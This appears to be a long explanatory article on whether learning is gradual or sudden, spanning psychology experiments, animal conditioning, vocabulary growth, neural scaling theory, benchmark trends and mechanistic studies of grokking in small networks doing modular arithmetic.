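| 5 | 20% | 84% | 60% |
| 10 | 7% | 95% | 60% |

The 60 per cent is above chance only because she may learn something between the error and the next trial. A cleaner test uses the trials before each learner's last error, when an all-or-none learner must still have been guessing. The all-or-none theory predicts 50 per cent correct throughout those trials, while the gradual theory predicts a steady rise.

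The number of errors per learner is another way to test the two theories. Both predict an average of 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5 under the all-or-none theory and only 1.3 under the gradual one. About one learner in six should make no errors under the all-or-none theory, compared with one in twenty under the gradual theory.

On these tests, a group of gradual learners can look somewhat all-or-none if its members learn at very different rates, because the gradual predictions assume that everyone learns at the same rate. If some people are slower, an error late in the session probably comes from one of them, so the success rate after an error climbs less steeply than in the table. The error counts also spread out more.

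### Rule learning in people

Researchers knew early on that averages could mislead. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review, quotes the psychologist Krechevsky insisting in the 1930s on "studying the actual individual as an individual". Psychologists at the time were debating whether animals learn by trial and error or test hypotheses before they solve a problem. Most researchers later switched to studying large groups of small animals and averaging their results, which encouraged the view that learning is slow and gradual.

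William Estes (1956), in *The problem of inference from curves based on group data*, warned against inferring an individual's learning curve from a group average, because infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same average. Researchers can still use averages to test a theory of individual learning, by working out what average it predicts and checking that against the data. Straight lines average to a straight line, but curves that level off at different rates average to a curve of another form. Individual records are noisy, however, and Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, were still weighing the risks of fitting theories to individuals against those of fitting them to averages.

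Hayes (1953) proposed a remedy, the backward learning curve. The researcher sets a criterion for having learned the task, finds the point at which each learner reached it, and lines up the records at that point before averaging them. When Smith and Ell treated their 50 imaginary learners this way, the average curve rose abruptly instead of gradually.

Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso tested the all-or-none theory more directly in the 1960s, in experiments on concept identification. Volunteers sorted items that varied in several two-valued features, one of which determined the category. In *Reversals prior to solution in concept identification* (1963), Bower and Trabasso switched the two category labels for some of the people who were still making errors. If those people had been gradually strengthening the right connection, the switch should have set them back, because they would have had to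 unlearn it. But they made about as many further errors before finding the rule as people whose labels stayed the same. In another version, the researchers switched the labels at every second error, and this did not noticeably hinder volunteers in solving the problem.

The result is strong evidence against partial learning of the correct rule, but it doesn't exclude all progress before the solution. Someone who had ruled out size and colour would keep that knowledge when the labels switched, and would be closer to the answer while still performing at chance.

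More recent experiments with backward curves found the jump in raw accuracy. Smith and Ell describe one in which people sorted patterns whose stripes varied in width and angle. They averaged 56 per cent correct before reaching the criterion and 97 per cent afterwards, and accuracy rose by 40 points between one block of six trials and the next. People who sorted rectangles by size or dot density went from 55 to 96 per cent, with a rise of 38 points between two blocks.

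### How lining up records can create a jump

Backward curves can also produce a jump where there was none. Smith and Ell's criterion was at least five correct answers out of six, sustained from then on. The block just before the criterion must therefore contain four correct answers or fewer, or the successful run would have started earlier. A learner whose true accuracy is a steady 95 per cent but who happens to have one bad block will appear to leap from 67 per cent or less to 83 per cent or more, though she learned nothing at that point.

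To find out how much of the human jump came from this effect, Smith and Ell simulated learners with 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the criterion, 10,000 times each. Simulated learners who scored 55 per cent before the criterion and 96 per cent after it had almost exactly those true accuracies, so nearly all of the 41-point jump was real. The effect is small for people who start close to chance because they rarely get five out of six by luck.

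The same check gave the opposite result for ALCOVE, a standard computer model of how people learn categories. ALCOVE compares each new item with stored examples and adjusts its weights by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method used to train neural networks. With the settings that best fitted human data, its backward curve appeared to show a large leap. Smith and Ell then froze the model's weights at each stage and tested it for 100 more blocks. Its true accuracy just before the "leap" was already above 90 per cent. After they removed the artefact, the curve for a second model, COVIS, which contains an explicit system for testing rules, also showed only gradual improvement.

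Researchers can't pause a person's learning while they test it, but each saved copy of a language model from a training run has fixed weights, so they can give it as many questions as they need to measure its accuracy at that point. This makes sudden changes easier to check for in language models than in animals or people, provided that there are enough saved copies.

Smith and Ell conclude that models trained by gradient descent can't explain human rule learning, because small adjustments inevitably lead to gradual improvement. This is true of the models and settings they tested, but not of gradient descent in general. Barak and colleagues also trained their networks in small steps on the switch-and-bulb puzzle, yet accuracy rose suddenly.

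### Individual animals

Much of the evidence for gradual learning came from conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts something such as food. *The learning curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) re-examined these experiments one animal at a time, using data on pigeons pecking at a lit key, rabbits and rats blinking in response to a signal, rats entering a feeding hopper and rodents learning mazes. In most animals, responding rose abruptly, often in what looked like a single step, from the untrained level to about that of a well-trained animal. The smooth curve in textbooks came from averaging animals that had made this change at different times.

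Gallistel and colleagues think an animal collects evidence about whether the signal predicts food and starts to respond once it has enough. In the traditional view, the strength of an association grows gradually. They argue that if this view is right, almost none of the growth is visible in behaviour, because responding rises from nearly nothing to its maximum during a tiny part of that growth. So we can't tell from an abrupt change in an individual's behaviour whether the learning behind it was also abrupt.

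Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, repeated the individual analysis and got a quite different result. He trained 23 rats for 18 days, with 20 trials a day. On each trial, a sound or light came on for 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet, while a sensor counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray. He fitted each rat's record with a flexible curve that can be anything from a slow rise to a near-vertical step. He left out one rat that had almost stopped responding.

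The other 22 took an average of 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their final rate of responding. The average fell to 97 trials when Harris adjusted differently for the rats' ordinary visits to the tray. The slowest rat took 357 trials and the quickest took 7, so the same experiment included both gradual and fairly sudden learners.

Harris then lined up the records at the trial where a program written by Gallistel's group found the most abrupt change. The average now jumped between that trial and the next. But Harris also made artificial records by adding random noise to smooth curves, and these showed almost the same jump when lined up the same way. The program looks for a place where a low count comes just before a high one, and a noisy record will contain such a place even if the underlying rate is rising slowly.

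A rat that doesn't respond for days and then begins to do so might seem to have learned suddenly. Harris found that a gradual model with a threshold described such records equally well. In that model, the strength of the association after *t* trials is

strength = *m*(1 − e^(−*kt*))

where *m* is its maximum and *k* sets the speed of learning. The rat responds only to the extent that the strength exceeds a fixed threshold. Strength grows fastest on the very first trial, while the rat still shows no sign of it. The threshold model and the flexible curve each accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation between trials, so there was nothing to choose between them. Most of the rest was noise from one trial to the next, which also limits how firmly anyone can rule out small steps.

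The choice of measure matters for animals as it does for language models. Harris cites an experiment in which Kehoe and colleagues followed individual rabbits learning to close their inner eyelid. The size of the movement increased continuously during training. Recording only whether the rabbit responded would have hidden most of that increase.

Later studies of individuals found both gradual and sudden learning. *Slow or sudden* argues that many animals change from novice to expert quickly and that averaging hides this speed. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* (2016) followed 20 rodents and found that performance mostly changed over about 10 to 20 trials, though sometimes almost from one trial to the next. The estimates used a window of 19 trials, about as long as the typical transition, so some changes may have been faster than they appear. Several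 of the animals also got temporarily worse within a session, which a single-step theory can't account for.

People learning to climb differed just as much. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* (2018) tracked how smoothly eight people moved on each attempt. Four improved continuously, two improved suddenly, one was borderline, and one didn't improve at all. The researchers sorted these curves by eye, and eight people are too few to establish how common each pattern is. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that everyone learning the same task follows the same kind of curve.

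### Why vocabulary growth speeds up

Averaging can also make learning seem to accelerate suddenly when nothing about the learner has changed. Many toddlers learn their first words slowly and then, at around 18 months, begin to learn them much faster. *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that vocabulary growth must speed up if a child learns many words in parallel and there are fewer easy words than moderately difficult ones. This vocabulary spurt therefore doesn't require a change in the child, such as the discovery that everything has a name, though psychologists have often explained it that way.

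In his model, the child makes a little progress on a word at each encounter and knows the word once that progress adds up to the amount its difficulty requires. Suppose the child meets 10,000 words equally often, and the number of encounters needed to learn each word follows a bell curve with a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000.

| Encounters with each word | Words known | Words learned since the previous row |
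| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 228 | 215 |
| 3,000 | 1,587 | 1,359 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 3,413 |

The child makes the same progress at every encounter. Vocabulary growth speeds up because many more words have a difficulty near 3,000 than near 1,000. As with the group of learners who each jump once, the curve shows only how the jumps are distributed over time.

The model shows that learning can accelerate without any change in the child, but a child who has had an insight about names could produce a similar curve. The acceleration alone therefore isn't evidence for or against an insight. Researchers who believe in one have to look for other signs, such as how quickly a child learns a word whose difficulty the researchers control.

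A benchmark score jumps only if language models start to get many of the questions right at about the same size. McMurray's model may also explain how this could happen without any skill that connects the questions. If the test's designers chose questions of similar difficulty, models that improve steadily on all of them as they grow will start to get most of them right within a narrow range of sizes.

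### Many skills in one loss curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of hidden steps to the smooth loss curves of language models. It proposes that a network learns separate skills and items of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Different predictions need different quanta, and models learn the most useful ones first.

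The theory assumes that a few skills are needed constantly and a great many very rarely. Number the skills in order of use, so that skill 1 is the most common. The share of predictions that depend on skill *k* is then proportional to

*k*^(−(α + 1))

where α is a positive constant. Suppose the loss is *a* on a prediction whose skill the model has learned and a higher value *b* on one whose skill it hasn't. After learning the first *n* skills,

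average loss = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (share of predictions that need a skill beyond the *n*th)

The skills beyond the *n*th have a combined share roughly proportional to *n*^(−α), so the part of the loss that the model can still remove falls as a power of the number of skills it has learned. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the loss follows the familiar power law in model size.

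With α = 0.5, the steps soon become too small to see:

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a skill not yet learned | Predictions that the next skill will improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 14% |
| 10 | 24% | 1% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.001% |

Learning the second skill would cause a visible drop in the loss curve, but the drop from the thousand-and-first would be too small to notice. In the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, each output made up a sixteenth of the total, so the steps were easy to see.

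The theory also covers training curves. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it needs more text to learn rarer ones. The number of skills learned then grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(1 + α), and the removable loss falls as the amount of text to the power −α/(1 + α). With α = 0.5, cutting the removable loss to a tenth takes a thousand times as much text.

Michaud and colleagues first built a case in which the theory should hold. They trained small networks on a mixture of several hundred separate switch-and-bulb puzzles, some common and some rare, with frequencies that followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly. Sudden learning of parts can therefore produce the kind of smooth loss curve that language models have. However, the experimenters chose both the puzzles and their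 frequencies, so the result is not evidence that ordinary text divides up in the same way.

The results were less clear in real language models. The loss on some individual tokens dropped abruptly between one model size and the next, while on others it fell gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the gradual cases, which they call polygenic, depend on several skills that models acquire at different sizes. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a sharp curve counts as one skill and a gradual curve as several, no curve for a single token could be evidence against it. The power law doesn't settle the question either, because the total could follow the same law if each skill grew gradually, with common skills growing earlier than rare ones. Estes's warning about averaging across people applies almost unchanged to averaging across skills.

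### Looking for the steps inside a smooth loss

To test the theory, researchers need to split the loss into parts without deciding in advance what the skills are. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss in two ways. It tracks the loss on each token separately instead of averaging over all tokens, and it divides each change in a token's loss among different directions in which the network's weights moved.

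The second split needs some explanation. A training step shifts millions of weights at once, and one can describe the whole shift as a combination of movements in a smaller number of directions, much as a walk to the north-east combines a walk north with a walk east. If the ground slopes down more steeply to the north, most of the drop in height belongs to the northward part. For a single token and a single direction,

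change in loss due to the direction ≈ (slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in it)

Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA, adds a correction for the curvature of the loss in each direction. They chose the directions in which the overall loss curved most at various points in training, and discarded any along which the average loss rose over the run. For each direction, they added up the changes in each token's loss over time to get a curve, then used a clustering program to group tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

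They first tried POLCA on a network with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to see whether it would find carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the column to the right. They measured the network's loss every 20 steps on 1,250 problems, with 5,000 output digits in total, and used POLCA to assign the loss to 50 directions. When they clustered the digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the position of the digit (hundreds, tens and so on), and at most 51 per cent of the digits in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97 per cent of the digits in the best group did. An older method that assigns the loss to individual weights rather than directions reached 79 per cent.

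The ordinary loss had largely levelled off by step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if the average step at which its tokens' curves sped up most came after step 1,000. 35.5 per cent of POLCA's groups had one, compared with 1.9 per cent for the older method and none for ordinary loss curves.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. After dropping 4 of 30 directions, they found that 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the loss changed in opposite ways. Along one direction, it fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Opposite changes partly cancel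 in an average, so averaging can hide progress even when the changes happen at the same time.

The recovery of carrying is the best evidence in the paper, because nobody gave the program any information about carrying and the ordinary loss curves did not reveal it. The evidence that the network learned carrying suddenly is weaker, because the paper defines a hidden breakthrough with the same formula that Chen and colleagues used to date the turns in BERT's training. That formula dates a change but does not measure its speed. Selection also affects the result, as it does when psychologists line up records at the jump. For each direction, the researchers removed the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average nearly half of the digits in the addition task and more than half of the tokens in the Wikipedia task. They then grouped the remaining curves by shape.

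A deeper problem is that you can write any smooth curve as a sum of curves that jump, since a jump up in one can cancel a simultaneous jump down in another. A jump along one direction is therefore meaningful only if that direction corresponds to a real part of the network's computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the choice of directions as an open question and say that each of theirs may mix several concepts. Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention in BERT to see whether it lost the skill, but Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't run a similar test by changing the network along one of their directions.

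They conclude that a breakthrough suggests the model "either knows" a concept or doesn't, "with little middle ground". The experiments support the more modest claim that different parts of a smooth loss curve can change at different times, and that some of these parts match skills a person would recognise. It is unknown whether the same is true of large models. The method needs copies of the model saved very frequently and a lot of computation to find the directions, and they have applied it only to networks with three layers.

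### A steady index and a steep benchmark

The overall progress of AI models also looks smooth in summary, although part of it is steep. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 analysis, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sharp break. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later.

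Over part of the same period, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing. The test consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported that the best score among leading models was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

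The two records are compatible because benchmarks differ in difficulty and their scores start rising at different times. An index that covers many benchmarks can climb steadily even while each score goes from near zero to near its maximum in a short period. Someone who followed only the index would have had no warning that scores on this particular test were about to rise sharply.

Both records plot scores by calendar date, though, so neither is a scaling curve or a training curve. Successive releases came from different companies and differed in size, training data, training methods and use of computing time. Scores also depend on the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. That 37-point difference is larger than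 the whole rise between July and September, and it involved no change in the model's weights.

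## Grokking, the delayed change from memorised answers to a general method

The best-known cases of late and apparently sudden learning come from small networks trained on a single task. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the missing entries. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. With a modulus of 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 90 + 10 = 3. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could learn that 5 comes between 4 and 6 only from the examples.

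In the main example, a network trained on half of a table for modular division got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out questions barely improved for 100,000 steps, then became nearly perfect at close to a million. The loss on the held-out questions rose for most of the delay because the network was becoming more confident in wrong answers.

The delay in this run is striking, but the rise took nine-tenths of the run and looks steep only on a logarithmic axis.

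According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, researchers discovered grokking by accident after a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The name comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean a very deep understanding.

Power and colleagues found that the delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When they trained networks on around 25 to 30 per cent of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. Removing five points would therefore multiply the delay by between five and eight. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out questions rose more or less together. On some tables, the networks failed on held-out questions even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

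Plots of the trained networks' weights sometimes showed the numbers arranged in a circle. Power and colleagues didn't work out how the networks used this circle.

### How a network adds with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set.

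The finished network treats numbers as angles. Adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock means turning the hour hand by another quarter of a circle, and the hand's final position gives the answer. The network does something similar in three stages:

1. It turns each input number *a* into an angle, *wa*, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each number is from the next.
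2. It combines the coordinates of the two inputs to get those of the summed angle, using the identities
cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

A smaller modulus makes this easier to follow. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 = 2. If *k* is 1, the score of each answer is cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7):

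| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The score peaks at 2 because 9 − 2 is exactly 7, a full turn of the circle.

A single wave isn't reliable with 113 possible answers, because some wrong ones score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds up waves at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the scores are as follows:

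| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 alone | Frequency 35 alone | All five added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 1.4 |
| Wrong by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.6 |

Every wave peaks at the correct answer, but their other high points fall in different places and partly cancel out.

### Testing the explanation by removing parts

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore rewrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves and deleted some of the waves, a test known as ablation. The loss rose considerably when they deleted any one of the five key frequencies, but fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

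They also changed the calculation at an earlier stage. When they removed the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. In another test, they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change.

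Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they generalised at different times.

### Three phases of training

Knowing the key frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to go back through the training run and measure how much of the finished method was already present. They used two measures:

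- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It is low if the general method can answer the questions without help.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer those questions from memory, without the general method.

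These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's ordinary scores barely change. It still gets the training questions right but relies less and less on memory. If the experimenters keep only the key frequencies, it can answer held-out questions long before it can without that intervention.

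Accuracy on new questions jumps during cleanup because the network loses the memorised part that was interfering with its answers. For a pair of numbers held out of training, the general circuit raises the score of the correct sum, but the memorised part adds large, irrelevant scores to other answers. Weight decay, which pushes all weights towards small values, gradually removes the memorised part once the general circuit can answer the training questions.

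Suppose the general circuit gives the right answer a score that rises steadily from 0 to 10 over a training run. On each held-out question, the memorised part gives some wrong answer a score that starts between 9 and 11 and falls steadily to 0. The network switches to the right answer when the first score overtakes the second, which happens between 47 and 53 per cent of the way through the run on every question. Accuracy therefore goes from 0 to 100 per cent within about a twentieth of the run. The questions switch at almost the same time because one circuit answers them all, whereas the grading rule in the *Mirage* account of benchmark scores couldn't explain why many questions would switch together.

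However, this can't be the whole explanation. In the made-up run, the held-out loss would fall from the start because the wrong answer's lead shrinks steadily, but in the real run it stayed high for thousands of epochs and then dropped. The process inside the network must therefore have sped up too, and other measurements indicate that it did. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and much faster during cleanup.

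### How gradual the change was

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from the gradual strengthening of a general mechanism and the later removal of memorised answers, "rather than being a sudden shift". Nanda told Quanta Magazine that "it's possible for things that seem sudden to actually be gradual under the surface." The restricted and excluded losses are good evidence that the network was changing while its accuracy stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the whole process was gradual.

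One problem is that the experimenters relied on hindsight, identifying the key frequencies in the finished network and then looking for them in earlier copies. Nobody following the run at epoch 5,000 would have known which five of the 56 possible frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version of excluded loss that deletes each frequency in turn and takes the worst result. This version gave broadly similar curves and could be calculated during training, but an observer would still need to know that the network was going to use waves. Nanda and colleagues also say that neither measure can predict when the jump will come.

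Experimenters calculate restricted loss after deleting noise that the network hasn't yet removed itself. A low restricted loss therefore shows that the general method is present, but not that it controls the answer. The strengths of two circuits can change gradually, while the circuit that determines the output changes quickly when one overtakes the other.

There is also evidence that a general circuit can form quickly by itself. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, it generalised without a delay, but its training and held-out losses still fell sharply together at some point in the run. Removing memorised answers can't explain that drop. A network that learned five-digit addition from an endless supply of new examples also had separate drops in its loss as it learned the individual digits of the answer. Limited data may therefore explain why generalisation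 comes after memorisation, but not why the change is fast.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found something similar in a network trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. They showed that adding angles is a special case of a method that works for any finite group (a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone). For rearrangements, the method uses tables of numbers called representations instead of angles. The network learned one representation around epoch 250 and a second around epoch 50,000, and the researchers describe each as appearing suddenly.

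The first of these representations, the sign, records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Knowing the sign of the answer cuts the possibilities from 120 to 60. A network that knew nothing else would have learned a completely general fact about rearrangements, but its accuracy would rise only from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks trained with different seeds learned different representations in different orders.

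### How the waves arise

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a theory that helps explain how growth can be continuous and still look abrupt. It studies a simpler network with two layers and no attention. Each neuron starts with random weights, which amount to a mixture of waves at every frequency, and by the end of training nearly all of its weight is on one frequency.

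Two things determine which frequency takes over: how strong its wave is at the start, and how well the wave in the neuron's input weights lines up with the one in its output weights. Better alignment makes the wave grow faster, and a stronger wave comes into alignment sooner. While the weights are small, the frequencies don't affect one another. For each one,

growth rate of input strength ∝ 2 × (input strength) × (output strength) × cos *D*

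growth rate of output strength ∝ (input strength)² × cos *D*

where *D* is the misalignment. In the simplest case, *D* is zero and the two strengths are in balance, so the equations reduce to a growth rate proportional to the square of the strength. That is the same law as in the simplified switch-and-bulb network of Barak and colleagues. If one wave starts 11 per cent stronger than another, the gap develops like this:

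| Share of time elapsed | Stronger wave | Weaker wave | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

The equations hold only while the weights are small, so the last rows show a trend rather than values a real network would reach. Still, they show that a neuron can change from a mixture of frequencies to almost a single frequency late in the process, without any break in its growth.

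Each neuron's scores combine a useful wave, which peaks at the correct sum, with noise that depends on the neuron's own alignment. In a large network the alignments are spread evenly round the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds the scores. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. They prove that in an idealised network two false peaks remain, at twice each input number, each half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, the true peak is at 2 and the false ones are at 3 and 1.

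He and colleagues also trained a network on three-quarters of the pairs for a modulus of 23. It memorised the training set by about step 1,000. The loss on held-out pairs then fell sharply until around step 10,000, after which accuracy rose slowly to nearly perfect.

Unlike Nanda and colleagues, they found that the memorised solution was already a noisy version of the wave method, with many frequencies growing together in each neuron. The network generalised by pruning the weaker waves, so it refined its existing solution instead of replacing it. The total size of the weights was also still growing when generalisation began, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it was already falling.

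The difference may come from the set-up. He and colleagues' network adds its inputs together first, so it can't distinguish 5 + 4 from 4 + 5. Three-quarters of the pairs were in the training set, so about seven in ten held-out pairs would have had their mirror image there. The network could answer those by memorisation alone, so held-out accuracy is a poor measure of generalisation in this experiment. The proofs don't cover grokking either, because they describe early training on the complete table, with small starting weights and mostly with a simplified type of neuron.

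### Other ways to do the same sums

Networks can also reach perfect accuracy by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found. When they fixed the network's attention to weight both numbers equally, it learned another method, which they call the "Pizza".

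A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point midway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The Clock has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates, which ordinary attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy for simple neurons. The scores for a candidate answer *c* are

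Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza makes its scores weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish their sums. A Pizza network reduces this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely got 32.8 per cent of sums right using only one circle and 91.4 per cent using three.

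The extra factor also makes the Pizza detectable. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various points between fixed and ordinary. Among those that placed numbers on circles, most used the Pizza below a certain setting and the Clock above it, with a fairly sharp boundary. They call this a phase transition, using the term more loosely than physicists do. A graph of accuracy would not show it, because every network they compared answered all the held-out questions correctly. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

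Restricted loss would not measure a Pizza network's progress properly, because it keeps only waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers and discards the part of the network's scores that depends on their difference.

Many networks may use neither method. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found variations of the wave method in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Zhong and colleagues altered the attention in their networks and set a very strict standard for what counts as a circle. But Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and twisted three-dimensional curves, and left detailed analysis of those networks to later work. Until someone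 works out what such a network computes, researchers can't calculate its restricted or excluded loss to check whether its method grew gradually.

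## What causes the delay in grokking, and whether language models show it

A network that has memorised its training examples already gets them right, so it isn't obvious why more training should change its method, or why the change should take so long. Nanda and colleagues showed that a general method for modular addition grows while memorised answers still control the output, which describes the delay but doesn't explain it. The proposed explanations lead to different predictions about what will lengthen, remove or even reverse the delay, and researchers have tested several of these predictions.

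### Getting the same answers from smaller weights

Training with weight decay minimises the sum of two terms:

total = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. After memorising the answers, a network can still lower the first term by becoming more confident, which takes larger output scores and normally larger weights. The second term penalises those weights. If two circuits both get the training questions right, the total is lowest when the circuit that produces high scores from small weights does most of the work. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call this property efficiency. They propose that grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to develop.

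Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general circuit handles new examples without any change. Suppose memorising needs 0.05 units of squared weight per example and the general circuit always needs 100 units. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 50 units, so it is more efficient, but with 4,000 it needs 200. The two circuits need the same amount at a critical size of 2,000 examples, and weight decay favours the general circuit only above that size.

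To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that the general circuit produced nearly all of the output. For a given output score, only the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew. However, the size of the weights needed varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some general ones.

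The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general method it has already learned. If researchers continue to train it on a small enough part of the same data, memorising again requires smaller weights than the general method, even though the general method still fits that data. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it "ungrokking". Held-out accuracy fell from perfect to near zero when the remaining data was below a fairly sharp threshold. The strength of the weight decay hardly affected the result, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more.

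Near the critical size, the two circuits might both affect the output and leave the network with middling accuracy, a result called "semi-grokking". The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six runs ended that way, including one with 83 per cent accuracy. The researchers suspect that many of these would have generalised fully with more training, so ungrokking is the more convincing result.

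The theory assumes that the general circuit develops slowly. In a simulation where both circuits developed at the same speed, there was no delay. Networks can also grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete.

### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network still generalised late, and the overall size of its weights grew during training, so grokking can't always depend on weights shrinking.

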